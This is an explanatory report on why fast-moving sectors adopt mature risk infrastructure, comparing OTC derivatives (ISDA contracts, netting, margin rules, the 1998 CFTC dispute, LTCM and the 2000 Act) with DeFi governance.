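# What makes fast-moving technology sectors adopt mature risk infrastructure

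## What is risk infrastructure, and when is it mature?

Risk infrastructure is the shared contracts, funds, tests, monitoring, rules and bodies that limit losses in an industry and determine who bears them. Building codes and deposit insurance are examples. Young industries usually have little of it. They rely at first on improvised safeguards, which are protections that one firm or project sets up for itself and can weaken or drop at will. Only some of these industries later build arrangements that keep working when a large participant fails.

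Fire insurance went through this change early. In *Systemic Risk Mitigation in DeFi*, the venture capital firm Placeholder recounts how London insurers, after the Great Fire of 1666, ran their own fire brigades and put plaques on the buildings they covered so that firefighters knew which to save first. Fire still spread between insured and uninsured houses. The insurers eventually replaced these improvised safeguards with risk infrastructure by pooling their resources in one service that would fight a fire anywhere in the city.

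Risk infrastructure is more mature in over-the-counter (OTC) derivatives than in decentralised finance (DeFi). OTC derivatives began as private contracts between banks and their customers, and the law in major economies now requires clearing or collateral for a large part of the market. DeFi, which offers loans and trading through programs on a blockchain, has automated many protections but has not settled who must do risk work, who pays for it or who is liable when it fails. Companies that deploy artificial intelligence now face similar questions.

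### Over-the-counter derivatives

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as a price, an interest rate or a default. It moves a risk from one party to the other. Standardised derivatives trade on exchanges. Two parties negotiate an over-the-counter (OTC) derivative privately, and one of them is nearly always a dealer, usually a large bank. Heckinger, Ruffini and Wells explain in *Over-the-Counter (OTC) Derivatives* (2014) that customers accept this market's lower transparency mainly because they can tailor a contract to the exact risk they want to remove.

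The most common type is the interest rate swap. Heckinger and Mengle's *Derivatives Overview* (2013) gives an example in which a customer agrees to pay a bank 5% a year on $1 million for five years, and the bank agrees to pay the customer a floating market rate on the same sum. Neither side pays the $1 million itself, which is called the notional amount. Over half a year, the customer owes $25,000. If the floating rate averages 4%, the bank owes $20,000, so the customer loses $5,000. If it averages 6%, the customer gains $5,000. A company with a $1 million floating-rate loan might want this contract because gains and losses on the swap offset changes in the loan's interest payments, leaving the company with a fixed interest bill.

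The Cleveland Fed's *Credit Default Swaps and Their Market Function* (2009) compares a credit default swap to insurance. Suppose an investor owns a bond worth $1 million and pays a dealer $10,000 a year for protection. If the issuer defaults and the bond falls to $400,000, the dealer pays the investor the $600,000 difference. The analogy is imperfect because traders also use these swaps to take on credit risk as a bet. In addition, the company whose debt the swap covers is not a party to the contract and need not agree to it, as Mengle notes in *Credit Derivatives* (2007).

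The over-the-counter (OTC) derivatives market is very large, though its notional amount, the figure people quote most often, exaggerates its size. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the industry's trade association, reports in *Key Trends in the Size and Composition of OTC Derivatives Markets* (2026) that notional amounts totaled $844.6 trillion at the end of 2025, including $545 trillion in interest rate swaps and $11 trillion in credit default swaps. The contracts had a gross market value of $22.8 trillion. After netting, which offsets what two firms owe each other across many contracts, $3.4 trillion of credit exposure remained, before counting collateral. *OTC derivatives statistics at end-June 2025* (2025), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), attributes 89% of the notional total to 65 dealers.

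### Counterparty risk and margin

The investor with the credit default swap still faces counterparty risk, the risk that the other side of a contract fails before paying what it owes. Here, the dealer might fail before paying the $600,000. This risk is greatest when the event that triggers the payment also weakens the party that has to make it. The Congressional Research Service (2015) uses the insurer AIG as its example of how large losses can build up without collateral behind them. AIG had written about $1.8 trillion of derivatives, including credit default swaps on mortgage-backed securities.

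In an interest rate swap, the exposure starts near zero and grows. The parties normally set the fixed rate so that a new swap is worth nothing to either side, and then revalue it, typically every day. Suppose that soon after the customer signs at 5%, the rate on new five-year swaps rises to 6%. The customer now saves $5,000 every half-year compared with anyone signing today, and the ten savings over five years are worth about $43,000 today. If the bank fails then, the customer has to pay roughly that much to get the same terms elsewhere.

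Margin is collateral against this loss. Variation margin covers losses to date: the bank hands over about $43,000 and the two sides adjust the amount as rates move. Initial margin covers possible further losses while the surviving party closes out or replaces a defaulter's trades. The international minimum for contracts that do not pass through a clearing house comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Margin requirements*. It sets initial margin, M, so that

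P(ΔV ≤ M) = 0.99

where ΔV is the rise in the contract's value over ten days, estimated from historical data that include a period of financial stress. If the five-year rate in those data rises by more than 0.4 percentage points in only one ten-day stretch out of a hundred, the bank in the example owes the customer about $17,000 on top of the variation margin.

In practice, a trade that small would escape the rule, because the standard lets two corporate groups leave up to €50 million of initial margin between them uncollected. Variation margin has no such allowance. The standard applies to financial firms and systemically important companies. Central counterparties, the clearing houses that become the counterparty to both sides of each trade, collect margin under their own rules.

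### DeFi protocols and the people who run them

A DeFi protocol is a financial service run by smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that execute when preset conditions hold. In a lending protocol, a user might deposit $150 of one crypto-asset and borrow $100 of another without a loan officer's approval. If the collateral loses too much value, the smart contract allows it to be sold to repay the loan, which is called liquidation. The collateral serves much the same purpose as margin in a swap. The large difference is that a borrower known only by a blockchain address can abandon the debt, while a dealer that runs short of margin still owes the rest and can be sued by its creditors.

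Somebody still has to decide that $150 is enough. In many protocols, the holders of governance tokens decide by voting on changes to the rules or delegating their votes to others. Such a group is usually called a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO. Some protocols use a multi-signature wallet instead, which carries out a change only when a set number of key holders approve it.

Token-holder governance is more concentrated than the name suggests. In *Who to regulate?*, a European Central Bank working paper, Born, Gati and colleagues studied four protocols (Aave, MakerDAO, Uniswap and Ampleforth) using data from 2022 and 2023, and tried to trace the largest holders and voters by hand. The top 100 holders had over 80% of the tokens. Most of the top voters were delegates, and the researchers could not identify about a third of the top voters. Proposals were most often about the protocol's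 risk parameters.

The concentration figure is uncertain because a crypto exchange may hold tokens for thousands of customers at one address, and the data do not separate those tokens from the exchange's own. The voters' anonymity matters more here, because they vote on the rules that decide whether lenders get their money back, and a supervisor who wanted to hold them to a duty would often not know who they were.

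### Five tests of maturity

The words "mature" and "immature" can easily become compliments and insults. The five tests below give them a more definite meaning. They are this reference's own working tests and have no official standing. A safeguard is mature to the extent that:

1. It binds when it is inconvenient.
2. Its money is in place before the loss.
3. It is independent of the people who earn the revenue.
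4. Firms across the sector share it.
5. It has held in a real failure or a drill.

Binding comes first because a safeguard can exist only on paper, which organisation theorists call decoupling. Boxenbaum's *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* describes how organisations under conflicting demands separate their formal structure from their actual production to keep the legitimacy the structure brings. Rules that anticipate evasion are harder to decouple from practice. For example, the Basel standard lets a firm apply the €50 million initial margin allowance only once to a corporate group. If its trades with three companies in the group each call for €100 million of initial margin, the firm must collect at least €250 million, rather than the €150 million it would collect by applying the allowance to each company.

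Money promised for after a loss depends on the solvency and goodwill of people who have just suffered it, so the timing of funding is a separate test. ISDA reports that leading derivatives firms held $524.7 billion of initial margin, which is collected before any loss, against contracts outside clearing houses at the end of 2025. Independence depends on who can reject a risk estimate. A trading desk does more business when margin is low, so it has reason to prefer a low estimate. The Basel standard lets firms use their own margin models only if a supervisor approves them first. This provides partial independence, since the firm still does the modelling.

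Sharing matters because business tends to move to wherever protection is cheapest. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision gives this as its reason for setting margin requirements internationally. But firms that share a model also share its errors, and one shared fund or clearing house is a single point of failure.

The history of fire insurance shows why a record of performance under stress belongs on the list. Massachusetts required insurers to hold sufficient reserves from 1837, and other American states followed. According to Placeholder, the Chicago fire of 1871 and the Boston fire of 1872 still wiped out many insurers across the country. Nobody can be sure that a reserve is sufficient until claims draw on it. Young sectors may have sound safeguards that no failure has yet tested, so a realistic drill counts too.

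### Three candidate drivers

Three things might lead a sector to adopt risk infrastructure. The first is loss, because firms learn from failures what can go wrong, and some careless firms don't survive them. The second is a mandate, a duty that the law or a supervisor imposes, with a penalty for breach. The third is professional norms, the standards that practitioners expect of one another whether or not the law requires them.

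These overlap with a well-known theory in sociology. Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in 1983 that three pressures make organisations in the same field grow alike. *The iron cage revisited*, reprinted in 2000, calls them coercive, mimetic and normative. Powell (2023), in a lecture also titled *The Iron Cage Revisited*, restated the conditions for each. Where competition is fierce and rewards performance, selection alone makes organisations similar. Without such competition, organisations in a well-structured field may still grow alike if they face common formal or informal regulation (coercive), if success is ambiguous or unpredictable, so they copy one another (mimetic), or if professions and certification shape them (normative).

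Professional norms fit normative pressure fairly well, but mandates are narrower than coercive pressure. *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) retells one of the original cases, in which the New York public television station WNET came under coercive pressure after cuts to the government funding it relied on. No law required it to organise itself in a particular way. A bank that refuses to lend to an uninsured business exerts similar pressure, which is not a mandate under the definition used here.

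Losses have no real counterpart in the theory. The closest is mimetic pressure, because after a failure nobody knows which safeguards work, so firms copy a respected survivor. But a loss can also bankrupt unprotected firms, which is selection, or frighten legislators into passing a mandate.

The theory also explains similarity, which is only one part of maturity, since a whole sector can converge on a weak safeguard. Nor does the theory predict that convergence will prevail over divergence. Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, points out that DiMaggio and Powell never claimed convergence was the more important of the two. Powell has since asked what happens when the three mechanisms conflict, and derivatives are one example. Lockwood (2020), in *From bombs to boons*, argues that private rule-making by ISDA and similar bodies helped to hold off public regulation before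 2008 by signalling that the market could govern itself. A professional norm can therefore improve one safeguard while delaying the mandate for another.

### What two cases can show

This report compares derivatives with DeFi because their outcomes differ, so the two are not a random sample. They also differ in many other ways, and the difference in age complicates the comparison most. The Richmond Fed dates the first widely publicised swap to 1981. G20 governments agreed in 2009, 28 years later, to require central clearing of standardised contracts, according to *Making Derivatives Markets Safer*, a summary by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators. DeFi became a fast-growing segment only in 2021, so what looks like resistance to mature risk infrastructure may partly be youth.

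The size and legal form of derivatives dealers both make government action more likely. A failure among them threatens the banking system, which gives governments a reason to act, and the dealers are easy to find. Four banks held 79.1% of US banks' derivatives by notional amount in early 2026, according to Compliance Alliance's summary of figures from the US bank regulator. A legislature can impose a duty on four banks much more easily than on anonymous voters.

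The drivers are also hard to separate within each sector. Lockwood finds that crisis, financial innovation and changes in prevailing ideas all affected one another, and that none was sufficient alone to change how governments regulated derivatives. The 2008 crisis resulted partly from the earlier decision to let the market regulate itself. It therefore makes little sense to treat the loss as an outside shock and the mandate as its effect, and no comparison of two sectors could show what percentage of adoption is due to losses, mandates or norms.

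Two cases can still refute sweeping claims. One large loss that led to no reform shows that losses are not sufficient, and one safeguard that spread before any law required it shows that mandates are not always necessary. Each sector also contains many safeguards with separate histories, so more than two comparisons are possible. For instance, the Basel standard exempts physically settled currency forwards and swaps from its margin requirements. It says that exchanging variation margin on them is already an established practice among significant participants, and that national supervisors should support that practice with guidance or rules. It does not describe exchanging initial margin on them as an established practice.

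## Why did derivatives dealers standardise their contracts before any law required it?

Swap dealers standardised their contracts because paperwork was holding back a profitable business. In the early 1980s most dealers had their own form of contract. *Landmark development*, an article in the trade magazine *Risk*, reports that the forms differed even on how to determine Libor, the interbank rate that set the floating payments in many swaps. Lawyers negotiated a complete agreement for every deal and could not keep up with the traders. In ISDA's *Starting Out* (2025), a roundtable of people from the association's early years, George Handjinicolaou remembers a World Bank swap confirmation that filled about 200 pages of telex. Carolyn Jackson, who joined Chase Manhattan's swaps team in 1983, says many deals matured before their documents were in place. Without those documents, a dealer might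 have struggled to prove its claim if a counterparty failed.

The investment bank Salomon Brothers led the effort to fix this. Dealers met in Palm Beach, Florida, in March 1984, and by July eleven banks were discussing a common text with their lawyers. Each bank favoured its own wording. Jeffrey Golden, then a lawyer at Cravath, Swaine & Moore, says people defended their wording because it was familiar, not necessarily because it was right. Another law firm had already lost the job because its draft looked too much like one firm's contract. Golden and his colleague Dan Cunningham therefore wrote a draft that didn't resemble any firm's contract, and began with a shared vocabulary.

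The dealers founded ISDA, originally the International Swap Dealers Association, in 1985. That year it published the Code of Standard Wording, Assumptions and Provisions for Swaps, which ISDA's *Marking a Milestone* (2025) describes as modest in scope. Awrey's *Limits of Private Ordering* (2014–15) explains that the Code was essentially a glossary. The first standard master agreements followed in 1987 and covered interest rate and currency swaps. ISDA issued broader versions in 1992 and 2002, and added standard collateral documents under New York law in 1994 and English law in 1995.

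### How the documents fit together

The master agreement sets the terms of the whole relationship between two parties, including what counts as a default and how one party can end their trades if the other defaults. The parties record their choices in a schedule and leave the printed form unchanged. They might choose English or New York law, or decide how large a default on other debts must be to count as a default under the master agreement.

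Each trade then needs only a short confirmation of its specific terms, so dealers can use a standard contract and still tailor each trade. For the five-year swap described earlier, the confirmation would give the $1 million notional amount, the 5% fixed rate, the floating rate and the payment dates. ISDA's published definitions explain the technical terms. Rick Grove, a former ISDA chief executive, compares the standard language to a library from which the parties can assemble any transaction they like.

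A collateral annex, which ISDA calls a credit support annex, sets the exposure at which a party must post collateral, the assets it may use and how often the two sides revalue their trades. Before the law set margin requirements, dealers could negotiate all of these terms or leave the annex out. Two customers with the same master agreement could therefore pose very different risks to a dealer.

The master agreement also makes all the trades between two parties a single contract. Otherwise, an administrator running a failed firm might try to keep the firm's profitable trades and reject the others. A related clause makes each party's duty to pay conditional on the other not being in default, so if one defaults, the other can stop paying while it decides whether to close out the trades.

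### Close-out netting

Suppose A owes B 70 on one trade and B owes A 100 on another. B fails, and its estate pays unsecured creditors 40% of their claims. With close-out netting, A ends both trades and claims the difference of 30. It recovers 12 and loses 18. Without netting, A must pay the estate the full 70 and claim the 100 as an unsecured creditor. It recovers 40 and loses 60.

Netting saves A 42 because A can use 70 of its claim, at full value, to cancel its debt. The estate would have paid only 28 for that part of the claim. Netting also reduces the collateral A needs from 100 to 30.

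The survivor first has to establish what each trade is worth. Golden says the drafters did not want courts to decide this, so they sent the parties to other dealers for prices. The 2002 agreement also let the survivor use its own models where market prices were unavailable or unreliable. Cornut St-Pierre (2015), in *Eligible Financial Contracts and the Many Faces of Derivatives*, argues that the agreement's special value lies less in certainty than in the discretion it gives the party that has not defaulted. That discretion lets a dealer close out quickly in a disordered market, but the dealer can also use it to choose a valuation at the expense of the bankrupt firm's other creditors.

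### Why private interest was enough

Dealers hedge much of what they sell to customers by trading with one another. In the 1980s they also began to hold swap positions themselves instead of only arranging swaps between customers, which Handjinicolaou considers one of the market's most important changes. As a result, large dealers both owed money to and were owed money by many of the same firms. None of them knew which would fail first, so a rule that protected the survivors appealed to all of them. It also cost them little, because the failed firm's other creditors bore much of the cost.

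Standard contracts soon made it easier for dealers to do business. Tom Jasper, who worked on swaps at Salomon, says the firm could not trade them as it wished without something close to a standard contract. Customers disliked signing a different agreement with every bank, and a master agreement spared both sides the cost of renegotiating terms for each trade. Most safeguards are harder to sell because they cost money every year and help only in a crisis.

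Each new user also made the standard more valuable to existing users. Awrey compares this to a telephone, which is of little use to someone whose friends don't have one. A dealer that knew the ISDA form could trade with any other firm that used it, and lawyers and courts had more reason to study it. The British Bankers' Association produced rival swap terms in the early years, as Rauterberg and Verstein note in *Private Regulation of the OTC Derivatives Market* (2013). ISDA recruited London dealers and later admitted customers as members. It had 80 primary members at the end of the 1980s and 224 in 2007, according to Morgan's *Market formation and governance in international financial markets* (2008).

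Collateral agreements spread similarly, although they cost the parties more. An ISDA survey that Morgan cites found that collateral covered 29% of derivatives exposure in 2003 and 63% in 2006. Rauterberg and Verstein report that 85% of the roughly 138,000 collateral agreements in use at the end of 2011 were ISDA's. The rise before 2007 is good evidence that a safeguard can spread without a mandate. But more than a third of exposure was still not covered, and the survey found that large firms used collateral most. The averages also don't show which counterparties had negotiated their way out of posting collateral.

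Network effects can preserve bad clauses as easily as good ones. Awrey cites research by Stephen Choi and Mitu Gulati on government bonds issued between 1994 and 2003. Many of these bonds required every holder to agree before the government could change the payment terms, which let a few holders block a restructuring. Issuers moved to majority voting slowly and unevenly, even after Ecuador and Uruguay had used a legal technique to get around the unanimity rule. ISDA's protocols partly address this problem by letting a firm amend its agreements with all other participating firms by signing up once, but someone still has to want the change. A common contract also does not make firms process their trades on time, and by 2005 dealers had another large backlog of unconfirmed trades.

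### What the contract could not do alone

Better drafting cannot give a party legal powers that it lacks, as dealers learned from *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham London Borough Council*. The council had traded interest rate swaps heavily in the 1980s. In January 1991 the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, ruled that local authorities had no power to enter into such contracts. The swaps were therefore void, including those of other councils, and banks could not collect the money they expected from them. Years of litigation followed over payments already made.

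Two parties cannot override the rights of other creditors by agreeing between themselves. English insolvency law already required a failed firm and its creditor to set off their mutual debts, and Morgan says most American and British banks were confident that netting would work at home but less sure about counterparties elsewhere. He quotes the anthropologist Annelise Riles, who found that the bankruptcy codes of Japan and many other countries predated derivatives and did not mention netting. According to the University of Sydney's *Book review* (2013) of Riles's work, the question became urgent in Japan after the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and the country's own banking crisis, when people feared that one bank's failure would bring down others. Japan passed a netting statute in 1998.

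ISDA lobbied for such laws and drafted a model for legislators to copy. Mark Brickell, its chairman from 1988 to 1992, recalls sitting with Federal Reserve officials in the Rose Garden as President George H. W. Bush signed the first American netting legislation. In 1990 Congress amended the US Bankruptcy Code to exempt swaps from the automatic stay, which stops creditors from collecting once a firm files for bankruptcy. ISDA's model law gives derivatives a similar exemption and protects them from rules that let an estate recover payments made shortly before a failure. Awrey reports that at least 40 jurisdictions had adopted legislation based on the model law by November 2014.

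Capital rules gave banks another reason to care about these laws. A bank must fund part of its exposure with its shareholders' money, and in the example above netting reduces A's current exposure from 100 to 30. The Basel Committee amended its capital accord in 1994 to let banks count the smaller figure, provided they had reasoned legal opinions that the relevant courts would uphold the netting. ISDA commissioned opinions for its members, country by country. Brickell, who represented the industry, says the market could not have raised enough capital for all its business without enforceable netting, and the drop in exposure in the example supports his claim.

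Regulators also used the capital rules to remove walk-away clauses, which let a party keep what it owed a failed counterparty after netting. Morgan writes that central bankers disliked these clauses because they wanted every trade netted out to see where the losses lay. The 1994 amendment denied netting treatment to contracts that contained them. The 1992 master agreement had offered walk-away clauses as an option, but the 2002 version dropped them.

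These laws made netting enforceable and rewarded banks for adopting it, without requiring any dealer to use it. The dealers wrote the standard before the law required one, but they needed the state to make it reliable.

### Who pays for netting?

Netting also changes what B's estate can pay, which the example of A and B held fixed at 40%. Suppose B owes its other creditors 400 and has 130 in assets, apart from the 70 that A owes it. Without netting, A pays its 70, and the estate has 200 to divide among claims of 500. Each creditor receives 40% of its claim, so the other creditors get 160. With netting, the estate has 130 to divide among claims of 430. Each creditor receives about 30%, and the other creditors get 121. A's loss falls from 60 to 21, and the 39 that A saves comes entirely from the other creditors.

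Riles made the same point about Japan, arguing that a netting law places ordinary creditors behind swap counterparties. Morgan calls this a political choice that legislatures have usually treated as technical. Governments may put the change in a clause or appendix of a finance bill, where it rarely provokes debate. Suppliers and employees with unpaid claims had no equivalent of ISDA to commission legal opinions for them.

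Critics also object to the effect on incentives. A creditor that expects to lose 60 will watch B's finances more carefully than one that expects to lose 18. Mark Roe argued in 2011 that the exemptions weaken derivatives counterparties' reasons to monitor one another and encourage firms to rely on fragile funding. The exemption from the automatic stay also lets all of a troubled firm's counterparties close out at once. Each then has a reason to do so before the others, and they may have to sell the collateral into a falling market.

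Defenders of netting reply that dealers are a special case. If B is a large dealer and the bankruptcy stay freezes its trades for months, A cannot tell whether its hedges still exist. It may replace them and then find that the old ones are still in force, or wait while its losses grow. A's own counterparties will start to doubt it. A rule that limits A's loss and lets it rebalance quickly may therefore prevent further failures that would also hurt B's other creditors. Lenders can also learn that netting puts derivatives counterparties ahead of them and charge a higher interest rate.

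This reply is a stronger case for netting between large dealers than for the full exemption, because an ordinary company's bankruptcy rarely threatens the financial system, and suppliers and employees cannot easily charge for the extra risk. It also defends speed without addressing the worry about a rush to close out. Lawmakers later accepted part of that objection. Resolution laws passed after 2008 let authorities suspend termination rights against a failing bank for a day or two while moving its contracts to a sound firm.

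### How lawyers and operations staff made the norm

Netting laws and capital rules made the standard worth using, but people still had to agree on its wording and apply it every day. Morgan, drawing on Sean Flanagan's 2001 history of ISDA, describes how firms that had fought over their own forms came to accept collective solutions. Golden credits the master agreement's modular design. Separate working groups wrote the terms for each kind of derivative at their own pace, so equity or currency specialists did not have to accept terms written by interest rate specialists. ISDA also ran seminars on the documents and opened offices in new financial centres, so that firms entering the market learned ISDA's practices.

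Much of the later work was routine. Feder (2017), in *Market in the Remaking*, says dealers need staffs of documentation specialists to ensure that contracts are enforceable and express what the parties intended. Riles studied such work during ten years of fieldwork in the Japanese derivatives market. In *Collateral Knowledge*, she argues that financial governance comes partly from the everyday use of mundane legal techniques such as collateral, and so from legal technicians as well as legislators. A clerk who refuses to process a trade without a signed master agreement is enforcing a professional norm, even if they think they are only completing a file.

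The norm also served its makers' interests. Cornut St-Pierre (2021), in *Legal Documents as Means of Financial Abstraction*, argues that bankers' lawyers removed references to the customer's business project from swap contracts. This helped the market grow, but it also strengthened banks' position against their clients and kept swaps at the edge of existing regulation. According to Lockwood, the law professor Frank Partnoy goes further and holds that the drafters designed the master agreement to evade federal regulation and state common law. Golden's account partly supports this, since he says openly that the drafters wanted to keep valuation disputes out of court. But the backlog alone gave dealers enough reason to write a standard contract, so the contract's existence is weak evidence of a plan to evade regulators.

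The dealers standardised only some safeguards. Derivatives exchanges already had standard contracts, clearing houses and compulsory margin. Over-the-counter dealers adopted the standard contract without the clearing house, and left margin to negotiation. Carruthers (2013), in *Diverging derivatives*, describes how their market nevertheless eclipsed the powerful Chicago exchanges while remaining unregulated. Lockwood's *The Construction of Financial Authority* (2017) finds that private governance concentrated on the firms' own needs, such as evaluating counterparties, and largely left out limits on borrowing and position size. ISDA's documents could specify how two dealers would settle after a default, but each dealer still decided how much to trade and how much collateral to demand.

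## Why did the warnings before 2008 change so little, and what was the exception?

The warnings before 2008 mostly produced advice that dealers could follow or ignore as they chose. Customers bore many of the early losses, a private rescue contained the most dangerous one, and in 2000 Congress removed most swaps from the authority of the agency that had asked whether they needed rules. The exception began in 2005, when supervisors pressed the main dealers to reduce a backlog of unconfirmed credit derivative trades. The dealers eliminated most of it in about a year, but still decided for themselves how much to trade and how much collateral to take.

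### Advice for dealers and losses for customers

In 1993 the Group of Thirty, an association of senior bankers, officials and academics, published a study of derivatives with 24 recommendations. Only four were for regulators, according to American Banker's *Rise in derivatives poses no fundamental risks to market study says*. Paul Volcker, the group's chairman, explained in the foreword that the authors were private participants in the market and had "deliberately intruded little on the domain of the regulators". The group advised firms to value their portfolios daily at market prices, test them with computer models and make sure senior managers understood why the firm used derivatives.

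Firms seem to have listened. American Banker's *Derivatives monitoring said to be improving* reports that in a follow-up survey of 125 dealers and 149 customers, nearly 95% said they were stress testing their holdings or would do so shortly. Only 19% had expressed interest in 1993. But the firms were reporting on themselves, and some of the 95% were only planning to test. American Banker's *Landmark Derivatives Guide By Group of 30 Credited for Keeping Industry* says that 54% of institutions were testing the riskiness of their holdings by December 1994. It also quotes a bank regulator who still considered the study a solid template five years later, and Robert Mackay, who called it the seminal report in the field. Mackay had directed the project, according to the biographical note in Culp and Mackay's *Regulating Derivatives*.

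The losses of 1994 and 1995 raised a different problem, which was how dealers sold to their customers. An affiliate of Bankers Trust faced fraud charges over derivatives it had sold to Procter & Gamble, Gibson Greeting Cards and others. Orange County, California, went bankrupt, and Merrill Lynch later paid $400 million to settle claims over its sales to the county. Brooksley Born's *Concerning the Over-the-Counter Derivatives Market* (1998) cites a government count of 360 losses by customers, 58% of which reportedly involved concerns about sales practices.

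These customers lost money because they had misunderstood or misused their contracts, or because dealers had misrepresented the contracts, not because a dealer had failed to pay. The response therefore focused on sales practices, with regulators bringing enforcement cases and five large dealers adopting voluntary sales standards. The losses gave nobody a new reason to ask whether the dealers held enough collateral against one another, although the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, had found that 14 large American institutions had $114 billion of gross credit exposure on derivatives at the end of 1992.

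### The dispute of 1998

Born chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures exchanges. In May 1998 the CFTC issued a concept release, *Over-the-Counter Derivatives*, to gather comments before deciding whether to propose anything. It sought views on registration, capital, record-keeping, reporting and clearing, and on whether the industry could regulate some of these matters itself. The agency said it was open to loosening its restrictions as well as tightening them.

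The CFTC had last reviewed the market in 1993. Born argued that the market had since grown quickly, less sophisticated customers had entered it and some swaps had become standardised. The London Clearing House had also asked permission to clear swaps, which the agency's existing exemption did not allow.

The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) objected on the day of the release and soon proposed a law to stop the CFTC from issuing new rules on swaps. Their leaders had already tried to talk Born out of it at a meeting in April. According to handwritten notes described in the Project On Government Oversight's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin said the financial community was "petrified", and Federal Reserve Chairman Alan Greenspan worried that the business could move to London. Nobody knows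 who took the notes or how closely they follow the speakers' words. Public Citizen's *Unregulated Derivatives Trading* repeats a report that Lawrence Summers, Rubin's colleague at the Treasury, called Born with 13 bankers in his office who predicted the worst financial crisis since the Second World War if she went ahead.

Questions alone could cause such alarm because the law was unclear. The Commodity Exchange Act required futures to trade on a regulated exchange, but nobody had settled whether swaps were futures. If a court decided that they were, privately traded swaps might be unenforceable, as the English councils' swaps had been for a different reason. The CFTC had therefore exempted swaps in 1993, provided that the parties were institutions or wealthy individuals, negotiated their terms individually, took each other's creditworthiness into account and did not trade on an exchange.

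Jickling (2003), in *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*, says that by 2000 the financial swap market met only the exemption's condition about who could take part. Many swaps had become standardised and interchangeable. Dealers had made swaps easier to trade, but this also made them look more like futures, so the exemption protected them less securely.

Summers explained in *Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony Before the Senate Committee* that the danger was greatest for swaps on company shares and bonds. The CFTC could not exempt futures on most of these securities from exchange trading, so if it claimed authority over swaps because they were futures, it would imply that many equity and credit derivatives were illegal. Summers said the release had upset a long-standing agreement to leave open whether swaps were futures. Dealers were reportedly withdrawing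 products from agricultural businesses, and a software company had reportedly chosen to locate its derivatives business in Britain.

Greenspan (1998), in *The Commodity Exchange Act and OTC derivatives*, made a broader case. The Act was meant to stop traders from cornering the grain market, but they could hardly corner the market in dollars or government bonds. He added that professional counterparties protected themselves with credit limits, netting and collateral, and by insisting on dealers rated A or higher. Dealers valued their reputations, and supervisors already watched the banks. He still expected derivatives losses to "mushroom" in the next significant downturn, and acknowledged that no widespread fall in asset prices had tested firms' risk management since 1994.

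Born replied that the release had not changed the legal status of any contract and that her opponents had produced no evidence of disruption. She did not believe that an official inquiry could dislocate a market worth trillions of dollars. The Act served to control systemic risk and protect customers as well as to prevent manipulation. She warned that the proposed law might leave parts of the market with no federal agency able to act in an emergency.

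The Treasury had a good argument about legal certainty, but it didn't justify leaving swaps unregulated, because Congress could have declared swaps enforceable and required margin on them in the same law. Greenspan explained why a dealer would look after its own interests, but not why it would consider the damage its failure might do to firms with which it had no contract. Born's case was also limited, because the CFTC had asked questions but proposed no margin rule. Nobody can know whether its inquiry would have reduced the exposures that mattered in 2008.

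### Long-Term Capital Management and the 2000 Act

Less than two months after Greenspan's testimony, Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) nearly failed. LTCM was a hedge fund, a private investment fund that faced little regulation. According to *Hedge Funds and the Collapse of Long-Term Capital Management*, it began 1998 with about $4.8 billion in equity, the part of its assets not funded by borrowing. It used derivatives and heavy borrowing to make much larger bets. Borrowing magnifies losses, so a fund that holds $25 of assets for every $1 of equity loses all its equity if the assets fall by 4%.

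The Federal Reserve Bank of New York convened LTCM's main creditors, and 14 banks put up $3.6 billion to rescue the fund. The GAO's *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) reported that examinations after the rescue found weak credit risk management at banks and securities firms, which had allowed LTCM to become too large and too indebted. Greenspan had described these same professional counterparties as managing their credit risks quite effectively. The GAO also criticised regulators for watching individual firms and markets but not addressing the links between them.

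LTCM was a much better warning about counterparty risk than Orange County, but its rescue prevented a disorderly default that might have forced Congress to act. In October 1998 Congress barred the CFTC from acting on swaps for six months so that the President's Working Group on Financial Markets could study the issue. The group consisted of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC.

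In *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), the Working Group called excessive borrowing the main policy problem. It favoured more disclosure and warned that direct regulation could drive hedge funds offshore, according to American Banker's *Clinton Panel*. It also asked Congress to give the SEC and the CFTC more power to get information from the unregulated affiliates of securities and futures firms. Years later, the five American securities firms most active in credit derivatives still generally booked those trades in such affiliates. The SEC could supervise the affiliates only because the firms had agreed to this, starting in 2004, in exchange for alternative capital rules.

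Born left office in June 1999. That November the Working Group, which now included a new CFTC chairman, agreed on recommendations for swaps. Its report, *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999), proposed excluding most financial swaps between sophisticated parties from the Act. It also proposed removing the legal obstacles to clearing them, provided that a regulator oversaw any clearing house. Congress followed this general approach in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of December 2000.

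The official inquiry into the financial crisis, whose members included Born, later called the 2000 Act a "key turning point" on the way to the crisis. Between the end of 2000 and June 2008, the notional amount of over-the-counter derivatives grew from $95.2 trillion to $672.6 trillion. The market had already been growing rapidly for years under the CFTC's exemptions, so the Act cannot explain all of this growth. More certainly, the Act replaced exemptions that the CFTC could reconsider with a statute that only Congress could change. It also allowed dealers to use clearing houses but did not require them to. Summers later told the inquiry that by 2008 the regulatory framework for derivatives was "manifestly inadequate", and Bill Clinton said in 2010 that he had been wrong to take his advisers' advice on them.

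### The Policy Group's advice

Large banks and securities firms responded to LTCM by forming the Counterparty Risk Management Policy Group in 1999. Its first report that year advised firms to get better information from clients such as hedge funds and to estimate what they would lose if they had to close out a failed client's positions in a falling market.

Firms followed this kind of advice unevenly. Dealers later told the GAO that they required hedge funds to post initial collateral for each trade, though the two sides negotiated the amount. But six years after a hedge fund had prompted the advice, some of the largest dealers were still making basic errors in judging hedge funds. When the SEC examined the five large securities firms between 2004 and early 2006, it found that some had miscalculated their counterparties' credit ratings, including those of hedge funds.

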